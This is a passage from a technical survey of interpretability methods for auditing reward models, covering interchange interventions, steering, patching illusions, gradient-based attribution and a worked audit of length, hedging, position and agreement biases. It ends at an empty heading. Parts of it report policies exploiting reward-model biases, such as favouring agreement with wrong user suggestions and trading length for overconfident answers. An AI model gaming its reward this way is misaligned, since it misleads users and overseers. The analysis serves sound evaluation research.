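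*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a more demanding way to interpret a swap. The researcher writes down a simple causal model with named variables and tests whether the network behaves like it. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets one variable to the value it would have for a different input and runs the rest of the model on the original input. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and compares the two results.

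Suppose the proposed model is that the reward equals an answer's quality, minus 0.7 if the answer hedges. The target is a plain answer with quality 2.1, so it scores 2.1. The source is a hedged answer with quality 0.9, so it scores 0.2. Transferring only the hedging from the source should lower the target's score to 1.4. A score of 0.2 would mean that the swap also transferred the quality, while a score of 2.1 would mean that it did not transfer the hedging.

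The responses in this test differ in quality as well as hedging, because pairs that differ only in hedging can't show whether the chosen directions also encode quality. Those matched pairs are best for finding the directions in the first place.

A concept may be spread across many entries of the activation, so Geiger and colleagues also define distributed interchange interventions, which convert the activation to new coordinates, swap values there, and convert back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the change of coordinates by training it to make the swaps produce the predicted outputs, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Studies usually report how often the output matches the prediction. For a reward model, the average difference between the predicted and actual scores would be more informative.

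### Adding a direction to one response

Steering adds αv to the activation, where α is a number the researcher chooses. A patch along v is the same operation with α set to the difference between two responses' activations along v, v·h(s) − v·h(t). Steering is simpler because it needs no source response, but the researcher has to decide how large a change is realistic.

At the final activation, the result follows from the geometry:

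r(h + αv) − r(h) = α(w·v).

The score changes linearly, with the same slope, w·v, for every response. If v has length 1, the slope is the length of w multiplied by the cosine of the angle between v and w. Dividing the slope by the cosine should therefore give the same number for every concept.

Nadaf's results for Skywork come very close to this. For each of six concepts, Nadaf averaged the differences in activation between examples with and without the concept, scaled the average to length 1, and added multiples of it from −2 to 2 to the model's activations. The library applies the change at the last token and uses the final layer by default.

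| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope of the score | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column varies by less than 5 per cent, and the rescaling step before the reward head could explain the variation. The slopes therefore give almost no information beyond the cosines. A linear head would give a straight line for any direction, including a random one, so the straight lines don't support Nadaf's inference that Skywork represents agreement as a linear direction.

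A second problem is that adding confidence and adding hedging both raised the score, although the two concepts are close to opposites. When v is a difference of means, w·v only reflects an average difference in score, so the positive slopes mean that both the confident and the hedged examples scored higher on average than their counterparts. The examples probably also differed from their counterparts in something else that raises the reward model's score.

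ArmoRM's slopes were about 1 per cent of Skywork's, but its scores also have a much narrower range. Its helpfulness slope was 0.0079 and its average gap on helpfulness pairs was 0.08, so one unit of steering moved the score by about 10 per cent of the average gap, compared with 13 per cent for Skywork. ArmoRM's slopes divided by their cosines vary from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because no single w describes a head whose weights depend on the prompt.

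Steering at an earlier layer is more informative because the effect on the score then depends on the later layers. For very small α, the score changes with slope g·v, where g is the score's gradient at that layer. For larger α, the relationship may be nonlinear. Steering shows only that moving activations along v can change the score. For the reward model to use the concept in ordinary scoring, changing the concept in real responses must also move their activations along v, and that movement must change their scores.

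### A direction that passes every test

A direction can separate two groups of responses perfectly and change the score when added or patched, even if the score doesn't depend on the difference between the groups. Suppose the final activation has two entries and the score is its dot product with w = (0, 1). A response in American spelling has activation (−1, 0), and the same response in British spelling has activation (1, 0). Both score 0, so spelling has no effect on the score.

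Now take v = (1, 1)/√2. As a probe, it reads −0.71 for the American response and 0.71 for the British one. Steering along it changes the score with a slope of 0.71. To patch from the British response into the American one, we add the difference in readings, √2, multiplied by v:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The score rises from 0 to 1, although neither response scores 1 and the second entry is always 0 in the data.

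*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The direction v combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but can't affect the output, with a dormant one, which can affect the output but doesn't vary in the data. Patching along v uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one. Patching the whole activation, or patching only along the difference of means, (1, 0), would leave the score at 0.

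They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to supply the last name in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop together and John then hands something to the other person, the right name is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order in which the names first appear, then patched between sentences with opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the average preference disappears, and above that it reverses.

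| What they patched | Inside a feed-forward step (%) | In the activation between layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

Inside the feed-forward step, a single direction had a large effect, while replacing all the activations had a small opposite effect. That step compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the step's weights with random ones, which suggests the effect didn't depend on anything the step had learned. Between layers, removing the part they treated as disconnected made little difference.

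*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats these results as facts about how networks distribute information. Wu and colleagues note that patching the learned direction in the feed-forward step changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components with effects of this size could change it together. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may not work for any other pair.

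Their main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and multiplies by output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The third entry clearly carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore makes a direction that carries the signal look illusory.

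The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we scale it back to length 1, the patch gives exactly 5. The same happens for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two. This happens because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, given by its output weights, and patching along it transfers the entire difference in output.

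A reward head also has a single output, so removing everything the head ignores at the final activation leaves only w, and the test just measures whether the two responses have different scores. Patching between layers, as Makelov and colleagues advise, doesn't solve this problem either. It works where later components use information from most of the activation, but after the last layer of a reward model, the head ignores nearly every direction. An auditor learns less from patching a concept direction there than from comparing the scores of a matched pair.

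At earlier layers, the auditor can compare the effect of the concept direction, the effect of the whole activation at the same place, and the score gap from editing the text. A direction with a much larger effect than the whole activation is suspicious. If editing the spelling doesn't change the score but patching a "spelling direction" changes it by 1, the direction doesn't show how the reward model handles spelling. Directions learned by DAS also need testing on new pairs, since training selects them for their effect on the output.

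### Activations that no response produces

The patched activation (0, 1) in the spelling example is unlike either response's activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining parts of two real activations can easily produce an unrealistic one. If real activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also measures shifts away from normal activations caused by patching along a difference of means, by sparse autoencoder reconstructions and by DAS.

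An unrealistic activation can change the output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed an example in which each of three units computes a weighted sum of a four-number activation and replaces a negative result with zero. The score is the sum of the three units' outputs. In a reward model, the example's two classes could be responses with and without a concept. The difference between the classes' average activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show the results of adding it to the activations for responses without the concept.

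| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| With the concept: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Without the concept: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the concept: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First response without it, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second response without it, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

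Steering gives both responses scores typical of responses with the concept. But the first response gets its score from unit 3, which is zero for all four real activations. Moving its steered activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest mixture of the two real activations with the concept, brings the score back to 0.

An activation outside the normal range doesn't affect the score if the change lies entirely in directions that the later layers don't use. An edit can switch on inactive units only in the layers before the reward head, because a linear head has no such units. Grant and colleagues also warn that an edit can look harmless on some inputs and change the output on others, which is a reason to test many kinds of prompt.

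A researcher can keep steering realistic by choosing α so that v·h stays within the range found in real responses. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15, which could easily push them outside that range.

Nadaf's library has an automatic check for unrealistic activations, but its default settings are unsuitable for a large model. It fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to ordinary activations and measures how far a patched activation a is from them:

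D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

The library flags the activation if its distance D is above 2. But for normally distributed activations with 4,096 dimensions, a typical real activation has D ≈ √4096 = 64, so this threshold would flag nearly everything. The library also classifies a flagged swap as harmful if it changes the score by at least a tenth of the original gap, so most real effects would be classified as harmful. A better threshold would be based on the distances of real responses that the researcher didn't use to estimate μ and Σ.

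Replacing many components at once creates a related problem, because the remaining components then receive unusual inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that replace the signals from outside a circuit, which is a set of connected components that researchers believe performs a task. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, the circuit with the better score on the usual test was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Restoring selected original signals in 100 of the persistent errors reversed 96 of them. A group of components that seems to explain a reward model's score under replacement may likewise do so only in the altered network.

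### Estimating the effect of a swap from gradients

Running a separate swap for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. If a swap changes part of the activation by δ, the estimated effect is g·δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to that part. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the components. The estimate is exact at a linear reward head, but it can be off at earlier layers because the gradient may change between the old value and the new one.

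Suppose the score depends on one number a through a − a², and the swap changes a from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 1. But the score is 0 at both ends, so the real effect is 0. The largest missing term is usually

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Here it equals −1, and adding it gives the right answer.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the absolute size of this term by that of the first estimate to check whether the estimate is reliable. A result well below 1 suggests that it is, while a result near 1, as in the example, means that the error could be as large as the estimate.

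The second derivatives have to include the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction. Their whole-network correction takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model the Skywork reward model is built on.

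They recommend estimating every component's effect first and then correcting only the unreliable estimates. Estimates of exactly zero are also unreliable, because a component can have no effect for a very small change and a large one for a full swap. The resulting shortlist is small enough for the researcher to run the real swaps in both directions and on many pairs.

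## A worked audit of length, hedging, position and agreement

Fein and colleagues audited five reward models using most of the methods described so far: pairs of responses that differ in one concept, a difference-of-means direction for each concept, and erasure of that direction at the final activation. They report probe accuracy, score changes and final answer choices for the same models, so their results show how well one kind of evidence predicts another.

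Four of the five models are recent and rank near the top of the leaderboard. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B start from two sizes of Qwen3. The fifth is the older DeBERTa-based model. Most of the test questions come from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, MMLU (academic subjects), BIG-bench (mixed reasoning tasks) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers).

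### Pairs, directions and erasure

| Concept | Example with the concept | Example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct mathematics answer, padded by a language model | The same answer before padding |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12." | "The answer is 12." |
| Position | The correct answer, when the prompt lists it first | The correct answer, when the prompt lists it last |
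| Agreement | An answer that repeats the user's suggestion | An answer that differs from the suggestion |

For each concept, Fein and colleagues subtract the average final activation of the second group from that of the first and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then edit every activation:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The strength α is 1 except in the test of stated confidence. Because the reward head is linear, the new score is

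r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h).

On the examples used to fit p, the average score gap between the two groups becomes exactly 1 − α times its original size. If hedging lowers the score by 4 on average, the gap becomes 2 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1. At α = 1.5 it reverses, and hedging raises the score by 2 on average. Full erasure therefore always removes the average effect on these examples. The informative results come from other data, individual questions, and whatever else the erasure changes.

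The audit edits only the final activation, so it can't show where in the network a dependence arises. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) intervenes on neurons instead and finds bias signals mainly in early layers.

### Length

For each mathematics problem, Fein and colleagues prepared a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer of about 184 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the concise correct answer above the wrong one, and how often it did so for the padded correct answer. If length made no difference, the two rates would match.

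All five models showed a length effect, but DeBERTa favours long answers while several newer models penalise them. DeBERTa did no better than chance on the concise answers. Erasing the length direction narrowed these gaps without making the models less accurate on concise answers. The padding came from a single rewrite, so the measured length effect also includes the effect of any other changes the rewriter made.

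Fein and colleagues then applied the same directions to RewardBench2, whose responses they had not padded.

| Model | Length probe AUC (GSM8K) | Score-length correlation before erasure (RewardBench2) | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
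| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.465 | 0.496 |

Length was least decodable from DeBERTa, but erasing it there had by far the largest effect, removing nearly all of the correlation. In the other four models, the probe was almost perfect, and erasing length changed the correlation by no more than 0.072. Fein and colleagues report these figures but do not make this comparison.

The comparison is limited because the AUCs come from padded mathematics answers, while the correlations come from ordinary responses to many kinds of prompt. RewardBench2 doesn't hold quality fixed, so some of the remaining correlation may exist because better answers there are longer. A small change in the correlation doesn't mean that a model ignores length, since the controlled test found an effect in every model. The table shows that erasure can have a small effect when the AUC is near-perfect and a large effect when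 it is lower, but with only five models, one of them much older than the rest, it can't establish that high decodability goes with low reliance.

The correlation rises in the newer models because of the sign of w·p. If padding lowers the score on average, w·p is negative, so erasure raises the score of any response with a large p·h, which is usually a long one. AllenAI's increase is larger than its sampling error, but the confidence intervals overlap for the two Qwen-based models. An auditor who expected successful erasure to bring the correlation to zero would wrongly conclude that it had failed on AllenAI, where it removed a penalty on padding.

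Fein and colleagues also ran one round of INLP to check whether a single direction captures length. The AUC of a new classifier fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 in four models but only to 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. They suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions, but that doesn't follow from the result, because INLP removes the direction of the classifier's weights and not the difference of means. In the earlier spelling example, spelling moved the activation along only one direction but was still decodable after one round of INLP.

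### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues measured the penalty on hedging by comparing how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one when both were direct and when only the correct one was hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Model | Hedging probe AUC | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | After erasure |
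|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.812 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 1.000 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.869 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.931 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 30.6 | −1.5 |

On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time, so the penalty for hedging usually outweighed the credit for correctness. After the erasure, the figure rose to 68.1 per cent. This is the audit's clearest evidence of reliance, because the two versions of each answer differ only in the hedge. However, the hedge adds seven words, and testing a neutral phrase of the same length would show how much of the penalty comes from the extra words.

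The AUCs are again a poor guide to the size of the effect. Skywork-Llama lost more accuracy than AllenAI, even though AllenAI's probe was perfect and Skywork-Llama's had an AUC of 0.869. That AUC is surprisingly low for a fixed phrase that a text search would find every time, probably because the probe pools answers to different questions, whose activations differ in many other ways. The signal is much clearer within a single question. Skywork-Llama's score is a linear function of the same activation, and on each benchmark it was lower for the hedged version of a correct answer at least 87 per cent of the time.

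Whether hedging raises or lowers the score also depends on the questions. AllenAI scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in 62.6 per cent of cases on PlausibleQA, but in only 5.6 per cent on the mathematics questions.

The erasure was guaranteed to remove the average penalty on its fitting data, but not to leave anything useful behind. Before it, Skywork-Llama almost always scored direct answers on MMLU above hedged ones. Afterwards, it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher on 65.4 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly, but on only 33.7 per cent of those it ranked wrongly. The penalty on nearly all hedging had hidden a weaker preference that depended on whether the model ranked the question correctly. The difference was smaller on the mathematics questions, at 59.9 against 50.8 per cent.

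Fein and colleagues checked that the direction also responds to hedging in ordinary text. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, rate how much uncertainty each response expressed in the 257 RewardBench2 pairs where the erasure changed the preferred response. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 out of 10, and the ones they replaced averaged 2.40. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the direction responds to more than one set phrase.

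The test of stated confidence, introduced earlier, correlates the confidence label that a reward model prefers on the correct answer with whether the model picked that answer unaided. A higher correlation means that the preferred confidence level tracks the model's accuracy more closely.

| Model | No erasure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
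| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |

Full erasure more than doubled the correlation in both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based ones. In the Llama-based models, the confidence directions apparently carried useful information as well as a general preference for high confidence. At α = 1.5 the average preference reverses, so the Skywork models may have chosen low confidence for almost every question, leaving little variation that could correlate with accuracy.

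The erasure helped some models and harmed others at full strength, but harmed none of them at half strength. An auditor should therefore report results at several strengths. Anyone choosing the best strength for a repair should use separate data, because choosing it on the test questions would exaggerate the benefit.

### Position

In the position test, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question appears in turn as option A, B, C and D. If order made no difference, accuracy would be the same in all four positions. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these positions, averaged over the four benchmarks.

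| Model | Position probe AUC | Spread before erasure (points) | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.653 | 22.3 | 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.642 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.935 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.889 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

DeBERTa scored the last option much higher than the others, and the erasure removed most of that difference. Skywork-Llama had almost the same AUC, but its spread was a fifth as large and the erasure left it unchanged.

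A reward model's scores can depend on position even when erasure has little effect. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the spread on the mathematics questions reached 17.2 points before erasure and was still 16.0 after, so its scores depend on position in some way that the erasure didn't remove.

The choice of pairs may explain this. In a second version of the test, which lists the options in running text, each direction comes from the same answer under two different prompts. Changing the prompt can raise or lower the scores of all the candidate answers together, and a direction fitted to such pairs may mostly capture this shift. Removing it would not change which candidate scores highest. A better direction would come from how the gap between two candidates changes when the options swap places.

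### Agreement with the user

To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so following a wrong suggestion means giving up a correct answer.

| Model | Follows a wrong suggestion (%) | Follows a correct suggestion (%) | AUC for telling the two kinds of agreement apart |
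|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | 0.491 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 0.606 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 0.613 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 0.771 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 0.566 |

All five models often follow wrong suggestions, but not every change of answer is due to agreement. DeBERTa switched from its correct answer on about 40 per cent of questions even when the user endorsed that answer. Extra text in the prompt seems to disturb its choices regardless of content, so its rate of 63.3 per cent overstates its tendency to agree. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt would measure this disturbance. The disturbance is probably small in AllenAI, which almost never switched from an answer that the user supported.

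Erasing the agreement direction often reduced harmful agreement, but it also reduced helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues measured helpful agreement on a different set of questions, those the reward model gets wrong unaided. On the mathematics questions in that set, a correct suggestion led AllenAI to the right answer 96.3 per cent of the time before the erasure and 27.6 per cent afterwards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BIG-bench, this rate fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent, while the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent.

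Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same directions as useful signals. The loss of help is weak evidence for this, because the measure makes some loss unavoidable. A model that ignored the user would repeat its original wrong answers to all of these questions and score zero. A fairer test would check whether the model still accepts correct suggestions after the erasure on questions it can answer alone.

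After the erasure, the rate at which AllenAI favoured wrong suggestions on the mathematics questions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. Removing only a tendency to agree would have lowered that rate. If the suggestions in the fitting data were correct more often than the alternatives, the difference of means would also reflect correctness, and erasing it could produce a false effect of the kind described earlier.

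The AUCs in the table measure how well classifiers separate agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a wrong one. Most are close to 0.5, and Fein and colleagues infer that the two kinds of agreement share a direction. The AUCs are consistent with that, but every example in the test is an agreeing response, so they don't measure whether agreement itself is decodable or whether the score uses it.

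They may also understate what the models can distinguish. AllenAI followed 99.6 per cent of correct suggestions and 58.3 per cent of wrong ones, so the score gaps between its candidate answers must depend on whether the suggestion is correct. Those gaps are linear in the final activation. As with hedging, a classifier given one response at a time can miss a difference that appears when comparing two answers to the same prompt. One could train a probe on the difference in activations between the agreeing answer and a rival to find out whether a better reward head could reject only the wrong suggestions.

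For a fifth concept, writing style, the audit reports correlations and probe results but doesn't measure how the score changes when the style does. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others. This measure correlated weakly with the scores, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size and reaching 0.37 for one pairing. Responses typical of a stronger language model may simply be better, so the correlations don't show that the reward models use style. Linear probes detected style with AUCs between 0.659 and 0.850, but this is evidence only that style can be decoded.

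### Benchmark accuracy and score gaps

Fein and colleagues checked for damage by measuring accuracy on RewardBench2 before and after each erasure. Average accuracy over the five models was 70.1 per cent before erasure and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent afterwards. Every erasure passed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 5 percentage points.

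They chose a margin of 5 points to match the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a model could drop from first place to about fifth and still pass. AllenAI's accuracy fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent after the length erasure, which counts as non-inferior. DeBERTa adds little to the average because it had hardly any accuracy to lose. Its mean scores for preferred and rejected responses differed by only 0.005. Testing each model separately, with a margin based on the smallest loss that would matter in use, would be more informative.

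Unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that a reward model didn't use the erased concept. Accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, so it stays the same if erasure changes the scores but not the top response. These score changes can be large, as they are in Skywork-Llama.

| Erased from Skywork-Llama-8B | Accuracy on RewardBench2 (%) | Mean score gap between preferred and rejected responses |
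|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4 | 20.22 |
| Length | 89.5 | 19.84 |
| Position | 89.4 | 11.86 |
| Hedging | 89.3 | 5.23 |

Erasing the hedging direction removed about three-quarters of the average gap, while accuracy changed by 0.1 points. Hedging moves the score a lot in this model, so its direction must lie partly along w, and other properties that affect the score will share that component. The erasure was therefore much less specific than you might infer from the stable accuracy, and the result doesn't mean that hedging accounted for three-quarters of the reward. Similarly, erasing position cut the gap by about 40 per cent but left the model's spread across multiple-choice options almost unchanged.

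The size of the gap affects how strongly training favors the higher-scoring response. If training penalizes drift from the starting policy with strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. If β is 10 and two responses are equally likely initially, a gap of 20.22 makes the higher-scoring one 7.6 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 5.23 makes it 1.7 times as likely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the audit, therefore recommends reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after any such edit.

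The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also puts effect sizes on a common scale. One point is about 5 per cent of the gap in Skywork-Llama but 36 per cent in AllenAI, where the gap is 2.81. The invented details that Wang and colleagues tested raised Skywork-Llama's score by 2.52, or about an eighth of its average gap. Changes in the mean score can mislead even within one model. Erasing hedging from AllenAI raised the average scores of both preferred and rejected responses by about one point, but widened the gap between them only from 2.81 to 2.95.

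### Choosing the best of 64

Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use a reward model. Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. They fitted the length directions on separate prompts.

For AlpacaEval, they compared the responses chosen before and after the erasure using a length-adjusted win rate, where 50 per cent means no change. For the mathematics problems, they counted correct answers. The correlations below are between score and length across the 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, averaged over prompts.

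| Model | Correlation before and after erasure | AlpacaEval win rate after erasure (%) | Correct mathematics answers before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.005 | 54.4 | 32.8, 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.011 | 46.2 | 71.5, 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, 0.087 | 51.5 | 68.3, 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, 0.032 | 51.7 | 71.9, 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, 0.041 | 51.8 | 65.8, 65.7 |

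The correlation moved towards zero in every model. Mean accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole increase came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The small changes are consistent with the correlations on those problems, which were already between −0.03 and 0.03 in the four newer models.

AllenAI's result on AlpacaEval is a clear failure, because its scores became less correlated with length but its chosen responses lost more often than they won. The length direction for this test came from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, which may also differ in quality. A small language model's longest responses may be repetitive, for example, so AllenAI's slight preference for shorter ones may have been partly justified. Lamparth and colleagues add that the length adjustment is imperfect. In one experiment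 they cite, a model's adjusted win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent depending on whether it was instructed to write longer or shorter answers, so a shift in length could account for some of AllenAI's loss.

The test also shows why the correlation has to be measured within prompts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length by estimating how the score varies with it and subtracting that trend. When Fein and colleagues applied this correction to the AlpacaEval responses, the mean absolute correlation across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look much better than it was for this purpose. On the mathematics problems, AllenAI's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent with the correction. However, Fein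 and colleagues did not tune the correction to each model, and Huang and colleagues had reported gains on other tests.

Developers sometimes use a reward model to keep the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. This use needs a different check, because the average score on each prompt also affects which responses are kept. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted an estimate of each prompt's mean score from the scores of six open reward models. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, so a best-of-64 test would not detect the change, but the responses selected across prompts became less helpful.

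### From selection to training

An edit that works for one policy may fail for another. Suppose that, once length is erased, a score equals quality plus half a point for each unit of expressed confidence. Selecting responses by this score will favour quality if the policy's responses hardly vary in confidence, but will often favour confident answers over good ones if they vary a great deal. The reward model's results on a fixed benchmark are the same in both cases.

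Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, edit, true reward and benchmark data but different starting policies. After optimisation, the edit succeeds in one case, makes the policy worse in another, and shifts the policy towards a different unwanted feature in the remaining two. No statistic computed on the benchmark data can distinguish the cases, even one that uses the true reward. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting policies, and measuring the output's length, confidence and agreement as well as its quality. Benchmark accuracy is still a useful predictor. In an experiment they cite with ten reward models, its rank correlation was 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the outcome of reinforcement learning.

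They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama, with and without an explicit length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence both stayed close to their starting values.

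Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence, which fits the hedging penalty the audit found in the same reward model. They did not test whether confidence had a larger effect on the score of the trained policy's responses, so the drop in accuracy could have another cause. The experiment also penalised token count directly, and erasing a length direction might have different side effects.

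## Testing neurons and sparse features

Erasing a whole direction can also remove other information that affects the score, so some researchers edit smaller units inside a reward model. One such unit is a neuron, a single entry in a vector that a layer computes, such as the hidden vector of a feed-forward step. Another is a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features.

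An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder then computes

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each z is the strength of one feature. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse, for example by setting all but the K largest entries to zero.

Neurons are part of the reward model, so editing them requires no second network. However, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept can be spread over thousands of neurons. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features tend to be easier to interpret, but the SAE's reconstruction ĥ never exactly matches the original activation h, and one concept may be split between several features.

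In most studies of neurons or sparse features, researchers select the units most strongly associated with a concept, then change those units and measure the effect on the score. The selection amounts to probing one unit at a time, so it can pick units that don't affect the score. Suppose one neuron's activation equals the length l, and another's equals l + e, where e is unrelated to length and has the same variance. Their correlations with length are 1 and 0.71, so a researcher choosing the best correlate would select the first neuron. If the later layers use only the second, fixing the first neuron's value leaves every score unchanged, even though the score depends on length.

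### Fixing the neurons that track style

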